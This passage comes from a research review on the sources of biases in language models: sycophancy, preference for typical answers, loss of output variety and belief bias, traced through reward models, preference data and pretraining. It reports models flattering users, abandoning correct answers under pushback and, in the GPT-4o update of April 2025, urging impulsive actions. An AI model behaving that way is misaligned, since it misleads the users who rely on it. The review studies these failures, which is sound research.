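To correct the reward models, the researchers took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and rewrote the rejected answer to include it. Retraining on these pairs reduced the average rate of contradiction from 39.4% to 32.5% and hardly changed results on a general test of reward models. The rate fell by about 23 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon. For sycophancy it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, though the margin of error is wide enough to include a fall of 11 points. The researchers attribute the rise to overcorrection, because the reward models already favoured agreeable answers slightly less than people did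 before retraining. Developers should therefore measure a reward model's bias before training against it.

### Agreement from other sources

If preference data were the main cause of sycophancy, sycophancy should rise sharply during preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this in three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The table shows three measures of sycophancy before and after preference training.

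| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, but the average change across all nine was only 0.3 points. The base models were already sycophantic, and most of the later increase in opinion and advice sycophancy came before preference training. OLMo 3 was an exception, as its tendency to side with the user's opinion rose another 11.7 points in a final stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

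The study is good evidence that a model can become sycophantic with little contribution from preference training, but weaker evidence about human raters. The developers of OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 built much of their preference data by pairing a large model's answers with a small model's, so few human choices may have been involved. Human ratings may also have influenced the earlier stages indirectly because, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, many of the example answers in supervised fine-tuning came from commercial models that had gone through preference training.

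The researchers also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They recorded each model's internal activity when it gave the answer that matched a user's opinion and when it gave the opposite answer. They then used the average difference over 450 questions to measure sycophancy in other texts. By this measure, chosen answers were more sycophantic than rejected ones in all three models' preference data. Fine-tuning examples scored about as high on average, and the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many of them as preference examples. But the measure may also reflect cheerful, personal writing, since the highest-scoring datasets tended to describe named people and contain words such as "glad" and "fun".

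The instructions for an AI judge can also reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write scoring rubrics for 20 desirable values, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the rubrics still rewarded it. The one for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they also produced a rubric that stressed the opposite.

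They then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, with a judge that followed one rubric or the other. After 1,000 training steps, models trained for the value showed unwarranted agreement in 39.9% of their answers, compared with 36.9% for models trained for its opposite. This gap grew from 0.34 points at step 10 to 2.95 points, and was in the same direction for all 20 values. Models trained with a neutral rubric showed unwarranted agreement in 37.9% of their answers, so stressing the values raised the rate by about two points.

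The researchers picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage agreement. Of 20 values picked at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can produce sycophancy without any human ratings, but not how often this happens. The gap was still growing when training stopped, so longer training might have widened it.

In the same study, telling a model about the user had a larger effect than the choice of rubric. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before their message increased unwarranted agreement in all 14 models, by 0.3 to 21.4 points, with an average of 7. A profile of a different person made little difference. The profiles and messages were artificial, so the effect on real users may be smaller.

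### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case from a released product involved user ratings. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

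The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

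These users were rating answers to their own messages, so the case is closer to Chatbot Arena than to the test in which crowdworkers judged other people's misconceptions. It shows that adding users' approval to the reward can produce a model that agrees too much.

OpenAI's explanation, which it describes as an early assessment, doesn't show how much of the change came from the ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with the same update without the new reward, or ratings that would show whether users preferred answers confirming their false beliefs. Much of the behaviour it describes concerned feelings and impulses, so users may have approved of the support without having any factual belief to defend.

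The check before release had the same weakness as the reward. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. If users' approval had helped to make the model sycophantic, a test based on their approval was unlikely to reveal the problem.

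## Whether preference data teach models to give typical answers

People may also approve of an answer because it reads like other answers to the same question. Zhang and colleagues added a bonus for typical text to the reward formula and looked for this preference in real ratings. In their paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, they argue that this preference is a major reason why trained models repeat themselves. In their opening example, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee tells the same one each time, in which the coffee files a police report because it "got mugged".

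Ratings that favour typical text could make a model's answers less varied. They could also lead a model to give a familiar wrong answer instead of an unfamiliar right one, which would be more serious. Most of the evidence concerns variety.

### Typical answers in HelpSteer

HelpSteer is a public dataset in which people rated each answer for correctness and, separately, for overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers in which both answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. They tested whether the more typical answer in each pair tended to get the higher helpfulness rating.

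To measure typicality, they used two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. For each answer they calculated $\bar{\ell}$, the average log probability that the base model gave to each token. The difference between the two averages was the only predictor in their version of the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(\bar{\ell}_A - \bar{\ell}_B)\big).$$

The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07. The 95% interval for Llama is about 0.43 to 0.71, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The effect on any one choice is moderate. An answer that is one standard deviation more typical than the other (about 0.6 on this scale) has roughly a 59% chance of getting the higher rating.

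The researchers also fitted the formula to all 28,283 pairs of answers to the same prompt, adding the difference in correctness as a second predictor. The estimates of $\alpha$ fell a little, to 0.46 and 0.49.

They then checked four more preference datasets with five smaller base models. Most of these datasets have no separate ratings for correctness, so they counted how often the preferred answer was also the more probable one. It was in about 54% to 62% of pairs, in samples of 2,500. These figures are weaker evidence than the HelpSteer result, because raters presumably prefer correct answers and a base model may give correct text a higher probability. Also, one of the four datasets contains GPT-4's choices instead of people's, and another mixes human and AI judgements.

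### Whether typical text is simply better written

A base model gives a low probability to an original turn of phrase, but also to bad grammar, contradictions and sudden changes of subject. Raters have good reason to mark answers down for these faults. Matching the answers for correctness doesn't rule out all of these faults, since a correct answer can still be badly written.

The HelpSteer analysis does not control for clarity or length. Length could matter because raters tend to favour long answers, and the later words of a long answer may be easier to predict from the earlier ones. The estimate of $\alpha$ therefore combines any preference for typical text with preferences for other traits that tend to accompany it.

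Separating the two is difficult, as Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, discovered when they tried to produce pairs of short stories that were equally good but not equally predictable. They used Zephyr, a small language model, and tried three methods:

- They asked for a story that the model would give less than 10% of the time. The results were no less predictable than its ordinary stories.
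- They raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose improbable words more often. The stories became much less predictable, but some stopped making sense. In one, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, "hasn't existed for centuries".
- They generated several ordinary stories for each prompt and paired a more predictable one with a less predictable one. The differences were smaller, and some of the less predictable stories still had breaks in logic.

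The two researchers read eight pairs from the second and third methods without knowing which story was which. They judged the more predictable story better in six pairs. Three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or lower out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the eight more predictable ones. But one less predictable story scored 4.5 and was judged much better than its partner, so a less predictable story can still be the better one. Eight pairs is also a very small sample, and the researchers had chosen four of them because the difference in predictability was especially wide.

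Developers collect ratings partly to reward clear writing, so they need to know which explanation is right. They could test this by having other people rate the clarity of the HelpSteer answers and adding this rating to the formula. If $\alpha$ stayed near 0.57, better writing would be a poor explanation for it. If $\alpha$ fell to near zero, these ratings would contain little prototype bias.

The correctness ratings raise a separate problem because they are also human opinions. Suppose a rater believes the equal transit story of lift and gives it full marks for correctness. If he also gives full marks to the correct explanation, the analysis treats the two answers as equally correct. If he gives the correct explanation a lower mark, the pair drops out of the matched set. The matched pairs therefore can't show how often familiarity leads people to misjudge which answer is correct.

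### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy they call "verbalized sampling", which requires no further training. The user asks for five jokes and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke.

The idea is that a model with narrow outputs gives the most typical response to each prompt. If the prompt requests one joke, that response is a particular joke, but if it requests five, the response is a list of different jokes. Asking for probabilities also lets the model show that some answers are more common than others. When the researchers repeatedly asked a model to name a US state, it answered California 95% of the time. When they asked for all the possible answers with their probabilities, the probabilities closely matched how often each state's name appears in a large collection of web pages.

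The researchers tested the method on creative writing with commercial and open models. The table shows how much a model's responses to the same prompt differed in meaning on average, on a scale where 100% is the most varied.

| Task | One answer at a time | Five answers at once | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Stories | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
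| Jokes | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |

The full method increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, but asking for five answers instead of one accounts alone for nearly 90% of the gain for jokes and about 60% for stories. When people compared pairs of outputs and rated their variety on a scale from 1 to 4, the full method raised the ratings from 1.83 to 3.01 for jokes and from 1.90 to 2.39 for poems.

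The new method's effect on story quality depended on the model. An AI judge scored stories by GPT-4.1-mini at 50.1 with ordinary prompting and 43.4 with the basic form of the method. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model, the scores were 65.8 and 65.9.

The new method hardly changed factual accuracy. On 300 short questions from the SimpleQA test, nine models gave the right answer 31% of the time with ordinary prompting. With the new method, the answer they ranked highest was right 33% of the time. At least one of five answers was right for 43% of questions with ordinary prompting and 45% with the new method. The extra variety therefore added few correct answers, although the result might be different for explanations than for short facts.

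The method's success doesn't show that raters caused the narrowing. Asking for five jokes would produce more variety whether the model had learned to repeat itself from people's ratings or from the example answers it imitated earlier in training.

### The stage at which variety disappears

If raters' preferences were the main cause of the loss of variety, most of that loss should occur during preference training. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 at each stage of its training. The base model scored 45.4%, and the score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training. Each stage removed about half of the remaining variety, but the larger drop in percentage points came before preference training.

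In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied the same question at each stage of Olmo 3's post-training. They compared three versions with 7 billion parameters: "Think", which reasons at length before it answers; "Instruct", which answers directly; and "RL-Zero", which was trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks, including summaries, mathematics, programming and stories, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage in percentage points, with the base model's variety set at 100%.

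| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Both Think and Instruct lost more variety during supervised fine-tuning than at any other stage. Karouzos and colleagues suspect that the size of the loss depended on where the examples came from. Think was trained on about 2.3 million answers from only two other models, while Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources. Instruct had also started from the fine-tuned copy of Think, so its own fine-tuning raised variety from 38% to 62% of the base model's level. This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, because the two sets of examples differed in other ways too, and nobody trained a model on the same kind of data from more or fewer sources.

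Preference training removed much more variety from Olmo 3 Instruct than from Olmo 3 Think, which had little variety left by then. Even Instruct's 23-point loss is poor evidence about human raters, because Olmo 3's developers produced much of the preference data without human raters and, for Instruct, added pairs judged by GPT models.

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence on imitation in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. They found that fine-tuning on more examples made a model's stories less varied. To prevent this, they placed labels such as topic and genre in front of each document during the initial training. During fine-tuning, the model learned to write a good answer from such labels, but the training didn't change which labels it tended to choose. On a test of story writing, this method closed about 85% of the gap in variety between an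 ordinary fine-tuned model and the base model. Since the method changed only how the model learned from examples, imitation alone can evidently cause much of the loss of variety.

Springer and colleagues also compared base models of different sizes with their publicly released instruction-following versions. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but after post-training the larger models usually wrote less varied stories. Asking for several stories at once made the stories more varied but did not close the gap.

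This fits the Tülu 3 results, where asking for several answers with their probabilities recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety. Karouzos and colleagues are more pessimistic and conclude that a change made after training cannot solve the problem by itself, but the only change they tested was making Think answer without reasoning first, which made it less accurate and no more varied.

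None of these results contradicts the HelpSteer analysis. Raters may well prefer typical text, and preference training may well further narrow the range of a model's answers. But much of the narrowing happens before preference training, so it can't be used to measure the raters' bias.

### Whether AI judges prefer predictable text

If developers replace human raters with a model, the model may have its own preference for typical text. Nik Khah and Bahreini describe a 2024 study in which Wataoka and colleagues reported that AI judges gave higher scores than people did to text the judges could easily predict. This would explain why AI judges often favour their own writing, since a model can usually predict its own text easily. In one of the datasets that Zhang and colleagues checked, GPT-4 also chose the more probable answer more often than chance.

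These results come from finished models, so they don't show whether training created the preference. Nik Khah and Bahreini followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through fine-tuning and preference training. At each stage, the model wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. The researchers then used the other family's base model to measure how surprising the stories were, meaning how low a probability that model gave each token on average.

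Stories from the trained versions of OLMo-2 were 7% to 9% less surprising than the base model's, and those from Zephyr were 24% to 25% less surprising. Almost all of the drop came during fine-tuning, and preference training then made the stories very slightly less predictable by this measure.

Next, every version judged 200 pairs of stories from the other family. The researchers recorded the probability that it would judge each story the better one, and estimated how that probability depended on predictability, holding length constant. Training hardly changed the judges' preference. The best estimates put every trained judge's shift towards the more predictable story below one percentage point, though the data are compatible with a shift of up to 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 points on the pairs that differed most in predictability.

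These upper limits may be too low, because they rest on only ten prompts. The models are also small, and larger judges may behave differently. Each pair also contained stories from two different stages of training, so the experiment can't separate a preference for predictable stories from a preference for stories from one of those stages. The attempt to solve this problem by writing equally good stories with Zephyr failed.

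The limits apply to the change during training, and a judge could have preferred predictable text from the start. OLMo-2's base model did have a slight preference for it. Both studies use the average log probability per token, so the judges can be roughly compared with the HelpSteer raters. For those raters, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 means that when two answers are otherwise about equal, a one-unit difference raises the chance of choosing the more typical one by about 14 percentage points. For OLMo-2's judges, the increase was 5 to 7 points. Zephyr's judges preferred less typical text, by 2 to 8 points, and most of these estimates are too uncertain to rule out zero. The studies used different texts and different models to measure typicality, but these results don't suggest that the judges like typical text more than people do.

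Asking a judge which story is "more creative", as developers who want more varied writing might do, worked badly in this experiment. The researchers paired stories with copies whose words they had shuffled. One trained version of Zephyr chose the shuffled copy as more creative 87% of the time, but chose the real story 88% of the time when asked which was "better".

### Less varied or less correct

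A model can become less varied and more accurate at the same time. On a set of school mathematics problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3's base model was right in 56% of attempts and the finished Think model in 93%. Some of the lost variety was wrong answers. When the researchers counted only correct answers, 57% to 64% of the loss remained in mathematics, but less than 10% on one set of programming problems.

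The formula for typicality bias shows how the same training can make some answers better and others worse. Suppose the bias squares the probability of each of the base model's answers, and the results are then rescaled to add up to 100%. The two questions below are invented.

| Answer | Ordinary question: before | After | Question with a popular wrong answer: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
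| Correct | 60% | 78% | 30% | 20% |
| Most common mistake | 30% | 20% | 60% | 78% |
| Other mistakes | 10% | 2% | 10% | 2% |

On a test with nine ordinary questions for every question with a popular wrong answer, average accuracy would rise from 57% to 72%, even though the model would give the equal transit story more often. Tests of average accuracy, such as the SimpleQA comparison, can therefore miss this kind of harm.

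The most relevant result in these studies comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Karouzos and colleagues found that the most frequent of a model's 16 answers to a question was right less often than the single answer it gave when it always chose the most probable next word. They suggest that the models' answers had converged on the misconception. But the most frequent answer was less accurate for every model, so the result doesn't show that preference training was responsible.

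The larger HelpSteer analysis could provide a first test of how much more typical a wrong answer has to be before raters prefer it to a correct one. This would require comparing the formula's separate weights for typicality and correctness, but Zhang and colleagues report only the weight for typicality. The comparison would also depend on the raters' own judgements of correctness, so experts would first have to check the answers.

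In a full test, raters would choose, for each question, between a well-known wrong answer, like the one to the question about lift, and a correct answer that is equally clear but less familiar. The researchers would then train one copy of a model on these choices and another on the same pairs with the raters' mistakes corrected. If the first copy gave the familiar wrong answer more often than both the second copy and the original model, it would have learned to do so from the raters' choices. Horter and colleagues have shown with simulated ratings that a model can learn wrong answers this way when most of the labels favour them. Researchers do not yet know how often real raters choose the familiar wrong answer, or whether they do so often enough to have the same effect.

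## Belief bias and representativeness errors in models: pretraining or human feedback

Language models make some of the same mistakes as the people who rate them. Models have called invalid arguments valid because the conclusion was believable, and in the Linda problem they have judged "feminist bank teller" more likely than "bank teller". They may have learned these mistakes from raters or from pretraining. A base model learns from an enormous amount of text by people who reason this way, so it may make the same mistakes before anyone has rated an answer.

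### Syllogisms with believable conclusions

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta et al., 2022) tested people and models for belief bias on new syllogisms that could not have been in the models' training data. All the models were more accurate when the logical answer was also the believable one. Their main error, like people's, was to accept an argument because its conclusion was believable. Syllogisms that people found hard also tended to be hard for the models. On an easier task, completing sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", believability made no significant difference to the accuracy of people or models.

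The best models of 2025 had almost no belief bias. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 40 syllogisms, each in four versions: the original, one with invented words such as "blargs" in place of real things, one with the premises swapped, and one with both changes. For six of the models, the table compares accuracy when logic and believability agreed with accuracy when they conflicted.

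| Model | Accuracy, agree | Accuracy, conflict | Valid arguments accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2% | 98.4% | 99.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% | 91.6% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3% | 58.3% | 42.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0% | 35.2% | 16.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.7% | 75.4% | 93.1% |

Four models had a gap of less than two points. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave the same answer to all four versions of a syllogism 99% of the time, so its answers can't have depended much on memorised wording.

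The large gaps lower in the table are poor evidence of belief bias. Poddar and colleagues counted conclusions about blargs, which make up half the set, as unbelievable. As a result, 64 of the 82 "agree" arguments are invalid, while 58 of the 78 "conflict" arguments are valid. A program that rejected every argument without reading it would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, and so appear strongly biased. Llama 3.2 3B rejected nearly everything, which alone would produce about 43 points of its 47-point gap. Gemma 3 27B accepted nearly all the valid arguments and many invalid ones, which shifts its gap in the opposite direction. The results for the best models are more reliable, because a model that is right 99% of the time has little room for bias.

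Researchers still treat the problem as open for other systems. A competition described in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) lowers a system's score if believability influences its verdicts on arguments. One entry, *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), uses a language model only to translate each argument into formal logic. A theorem prover, a program with no information about what is believable, then decides the verdict.

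### The Linda problem and its rewordings

In early tests reported in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023), ChatGPT consistently made the error in the Linda problem. Newer models may answer this famous problem correctly from memory, so researchers now reword it. *A Peek into Token Bias* (2024) replaces Linda with Bob, a keen environmentalist, and asks whether he is more likely to work for a renewable energy company, or to work for one and belong to an environmental group.

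*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) changes the right answer to the Linda problem as well. Its description states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, and the choice is between "bank teller" and "active in the feminist movement". Since the description makes the second option certain, a model that recalls the usual solution will get it wrong. The paper lists the solution by OpenAI's reasoning model o1 among its examples of answers contaminated by the original puzzle, though some contaminated answers still reach the right conclusion.

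Memorising a famous question can therefore help a model answer it but cause errors on an altered version. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) measured both effects in nine models, using riddles and matched questions that look like riddles but have literal answers. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more often it solved that riddle and the less often it answered the matching question correctly. On average, the models treated about half of the literal questions as if they contained a trick.

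Jev, a model that returns a choice and a set of probabilities instead of text, shows the sharpest contrast between versions of a Linda-type problem. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) asked it whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. Jev answered the original version correctly in all 500 attempts and an adapted version wrongly in all 500. On the adapted version, it gave the correct answer an average probability of less than 3%.

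Asking one question 500 times can show that an error is stable but not that it is common across problems, so the researchers collected another 15,000 responses to 30 problems of the same kind. Jev broke the rule of probability in 54% of these responses, and its accuracy depended heavily on the wording and the order of the options. Jev is built for fast decisions, so these results don't show how a model that reasons at length would do.

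Imperatrice and colleagues also found biases that counting answers would miss. They tested whether money already spent on a project makes further investment more attractive, and Jev declined to invest in all 2,000 responses. But in the original version of the problem, mentioning the earlier spending raised the average probability Jev gave to investing from 1% to between 6% and 7%.

### Before and after instruction training

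If models learned these errors from raters, base models should make fewer of them. Lampinen and colleagues found no consistent difference between base models and models trained to follow instructions. The base models already showed belief bias, and the instruction-trained Flan-PaLM 2 performed much like the large PaLM 2 base model.

They suggest two ways a base model could acquire the bias. It might copy the faulty inferences that people write down, or it might learn that most text describes believable things, which makes a believable conclusion a good prediction regardless of the premises. The second explanation doesn't require the text to contain any bad reasoning, so removing people's logical errors from the training data might not remove the bias.

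In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) came to a different result. They compared base models with versions given instruction training, a form of supervised fine-tuning. They tested belief bias and two biases in choosing between products or gambles. They measured belief bias by comparing answers to arguments about real things with answers to arguments of the same form about invented things. A score of 0 means the real content made no difference, and 1 is the strongest possible bias in the human direction. In each cell of the table, the first score is for valid arguments and the second for invalid ones.

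| Family | Base model | After instruction training | After RLHF as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.00, 0.04 | 0.19, 0.55 | 0.21, 0.65 |
| T5 (11B) | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.50, 0.39 | not tested |
| Mistral 7B | 0.01, 0.05 | 0.26, 0.31 | not tested |

Most of the increase came with instruction training. In the T5 row, the instruction data consisted of language tasks, not ratings of answers, so belief bias can evidently become much stronger without any preference data. Only the last column relates to human feedback, and the scores there rose by just 0.02 and 0.10. OpenAI hasn't published exactly how those two GPT-3 models differ, so even this small rise may have another cause.

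The scores near zero don't prove that the base models were free of bias. A model that can't follow the task, and answers "valid" regardless of the argument, also scores zero. Within the GPT-3 family, bias rose together with accuracy, as it would if training had made an existing bias visible. The researchers also had to collect answers from the two kinds of model differently, taking the base models' answers from the probabilities of a fixed list of replies and the trained models' answers from the text they wrote. Greater accuracy doesn't always bring more bias, since GPT-4 was more accurate than any of the GPT-3 models, at 84%, but showed less belief bias than both trained versions.

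### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the influence of the base model from that of the instruction data. They used two open base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had trained them to follow instructions with different datasets (Tulu-2 for OLMo and Flan for T5). They trained each base model on each dataset three times, using different random seeds to vary details such as the order of the examples. This produced 12 models.

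They then measured 32 biases in each model, most of them with questions about management decisions. Each model's 32 scores form a list, and the distance between two lists shows how different the models' biases are. To find out whether models group by base model or by instruction data, the researchers used the silhouette score. For each model $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance from the other models in its group and $b_i$ its average distance from those in the other group. Then

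$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)},$$

and the score for a grouping is the average of $s_i$. It is 1 for perfectly separate groups and about 0 for arbitrary ones.

Grouping by base model scored 0.104, by instruction data 0.028, and at random 0.014. Models with different base models were about 12% further apart than models with the same one, while different instruction data increased the distance by about 4%. The base model therefore mattered more, but both groupings were loose. The same order held in six models that other developers had built from Llama 2 and Mistral.

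The result is much clearer for belief bias alone. The table shows the average scores for valid arguments over the three seeds.

| Base model | Flan data | Tulu-2 data |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | −0.23 | −0.20 |
| T5-11B | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Changing the instruction data hardly affected these scores, but changing the base model reversed their direction. On the benchmark's own test of confirmation bias, the averages for all four combinations lay between −0.07 and 0.04, so there was too little bias to trace to either the base model or the instruction data.

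This is good evidence that a base model influences which biases appear later, but the experiment may understate the effect of the instruction data. To save computing time, Itzhak and colleagues used 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples and trained only a small set of added parameters. Their T5 model trained on Flan scored 0.10 for belief bias on valid arguments, compared with 0.50 for the original model trained on the full dataset, so their copy lacked most of the effect they wanted to explain. The two base models also differ in size and architecture, so "pretraining" here covers more than the text they learned from.

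A measure of similarity can also miss a change that affects every model. Suppose one base model accepts 20% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, another accepts 60%, and raters give acceptance a bonus of 0.1. With $\beta = 0.1$, ideal preference training would multiply the odds of acceptance by 2.7 in both models, raising the rates to about 40% and 80%. The models would still group by base model because they would still be 40 points apart, even though the ratings had doubled the first model's error rate. Raters may therefore have strengthened a bias that the base model already had.

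The experiment also contains no preference ratings. The nearest evidence about them comes from reward models, which can inherit traits from their base models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used reward models to score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of these models on the same preference data, one based on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom".

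Christian and colleagues compared ten leading reward models and found that those based on Llama ranked words about personal achievement higher, while those based on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The probabilities that the base models assigned to these words differed in the same way. The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. These are differences in values, not errors of logic, but they make a reward model's preferences weaker evidence of what its raters preferred.

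### Training on raters with opposite beliefs

An experiment on human feedback would have to keep the base model fixed and change only the raters. Researchers could recruit one group who believe the equal transit explanation of lift and another who believe that wings turn air downward, and have both groups compare the same pairs of answers. They would train a copy of the model on each group's choices, repeat this with several random seeds, and test the copies on new questions, such as why an aeroplane can fly upside down. All the copies would share their pretraining, prompts and answers, so a consistent difference between the two groups' copies would have to come from the labels.

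Even a small bias should be visible. If each group adds a bonus of $c$ to answers that fit its own belief, and the two theories otherwise have equal rewards, ideal training makes the copies' odds of giving the equal transit story differ by a factor of

$$e^{2c/\beta}.$$

With $c = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is 2.7. If the original model gave the story half the time, one copy would give it 62% of the time and the other 38%.

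A difference on questions about flight would show that the model had learned the raters' belief, but not that it had acquired belief bias, which is a more general fault. To test for belief bias, the researchers would need syllogisms on unrelated subjects and a third copy trained on the same answers with expert-checked labels. If the first two copies had learned belief bias from the raters' labels, they would show about the same amount of it, and more than the third.

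Some studies of political opinion use part of this design. *PoliTune* (2024) trained Llama3-8B on a left-leaning and a right-leaning set of preference data, and reports that the right-leaning set shifted the model's answers on a separate political test to the right. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) trained a version of GPT-3.5 on right-leaning magazines and books, and its answers also shifted to the right on four political tests. Both results show that a deliberate slant in training data can carry over to new questions. But the second study used texts, not ratings, and the first chose its data to express an ideology. Ordinary raters who are trying to be accurate may produce a much weaker slant.

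*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) shows why two fine-tuned copies of a model must be compared with each other and not just with the original. Terry trained one copy to prefer sports teams from the American coasts and another to prefer teams from the South, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both copies' political answers differed greatly from the original model's but were usually similar to each other. If he had trained only the Southern copy, he might have attributed the change to its preference for Southern teams. A copy trained on randomly assigned labels would help show how much of any change comes from the training itself.
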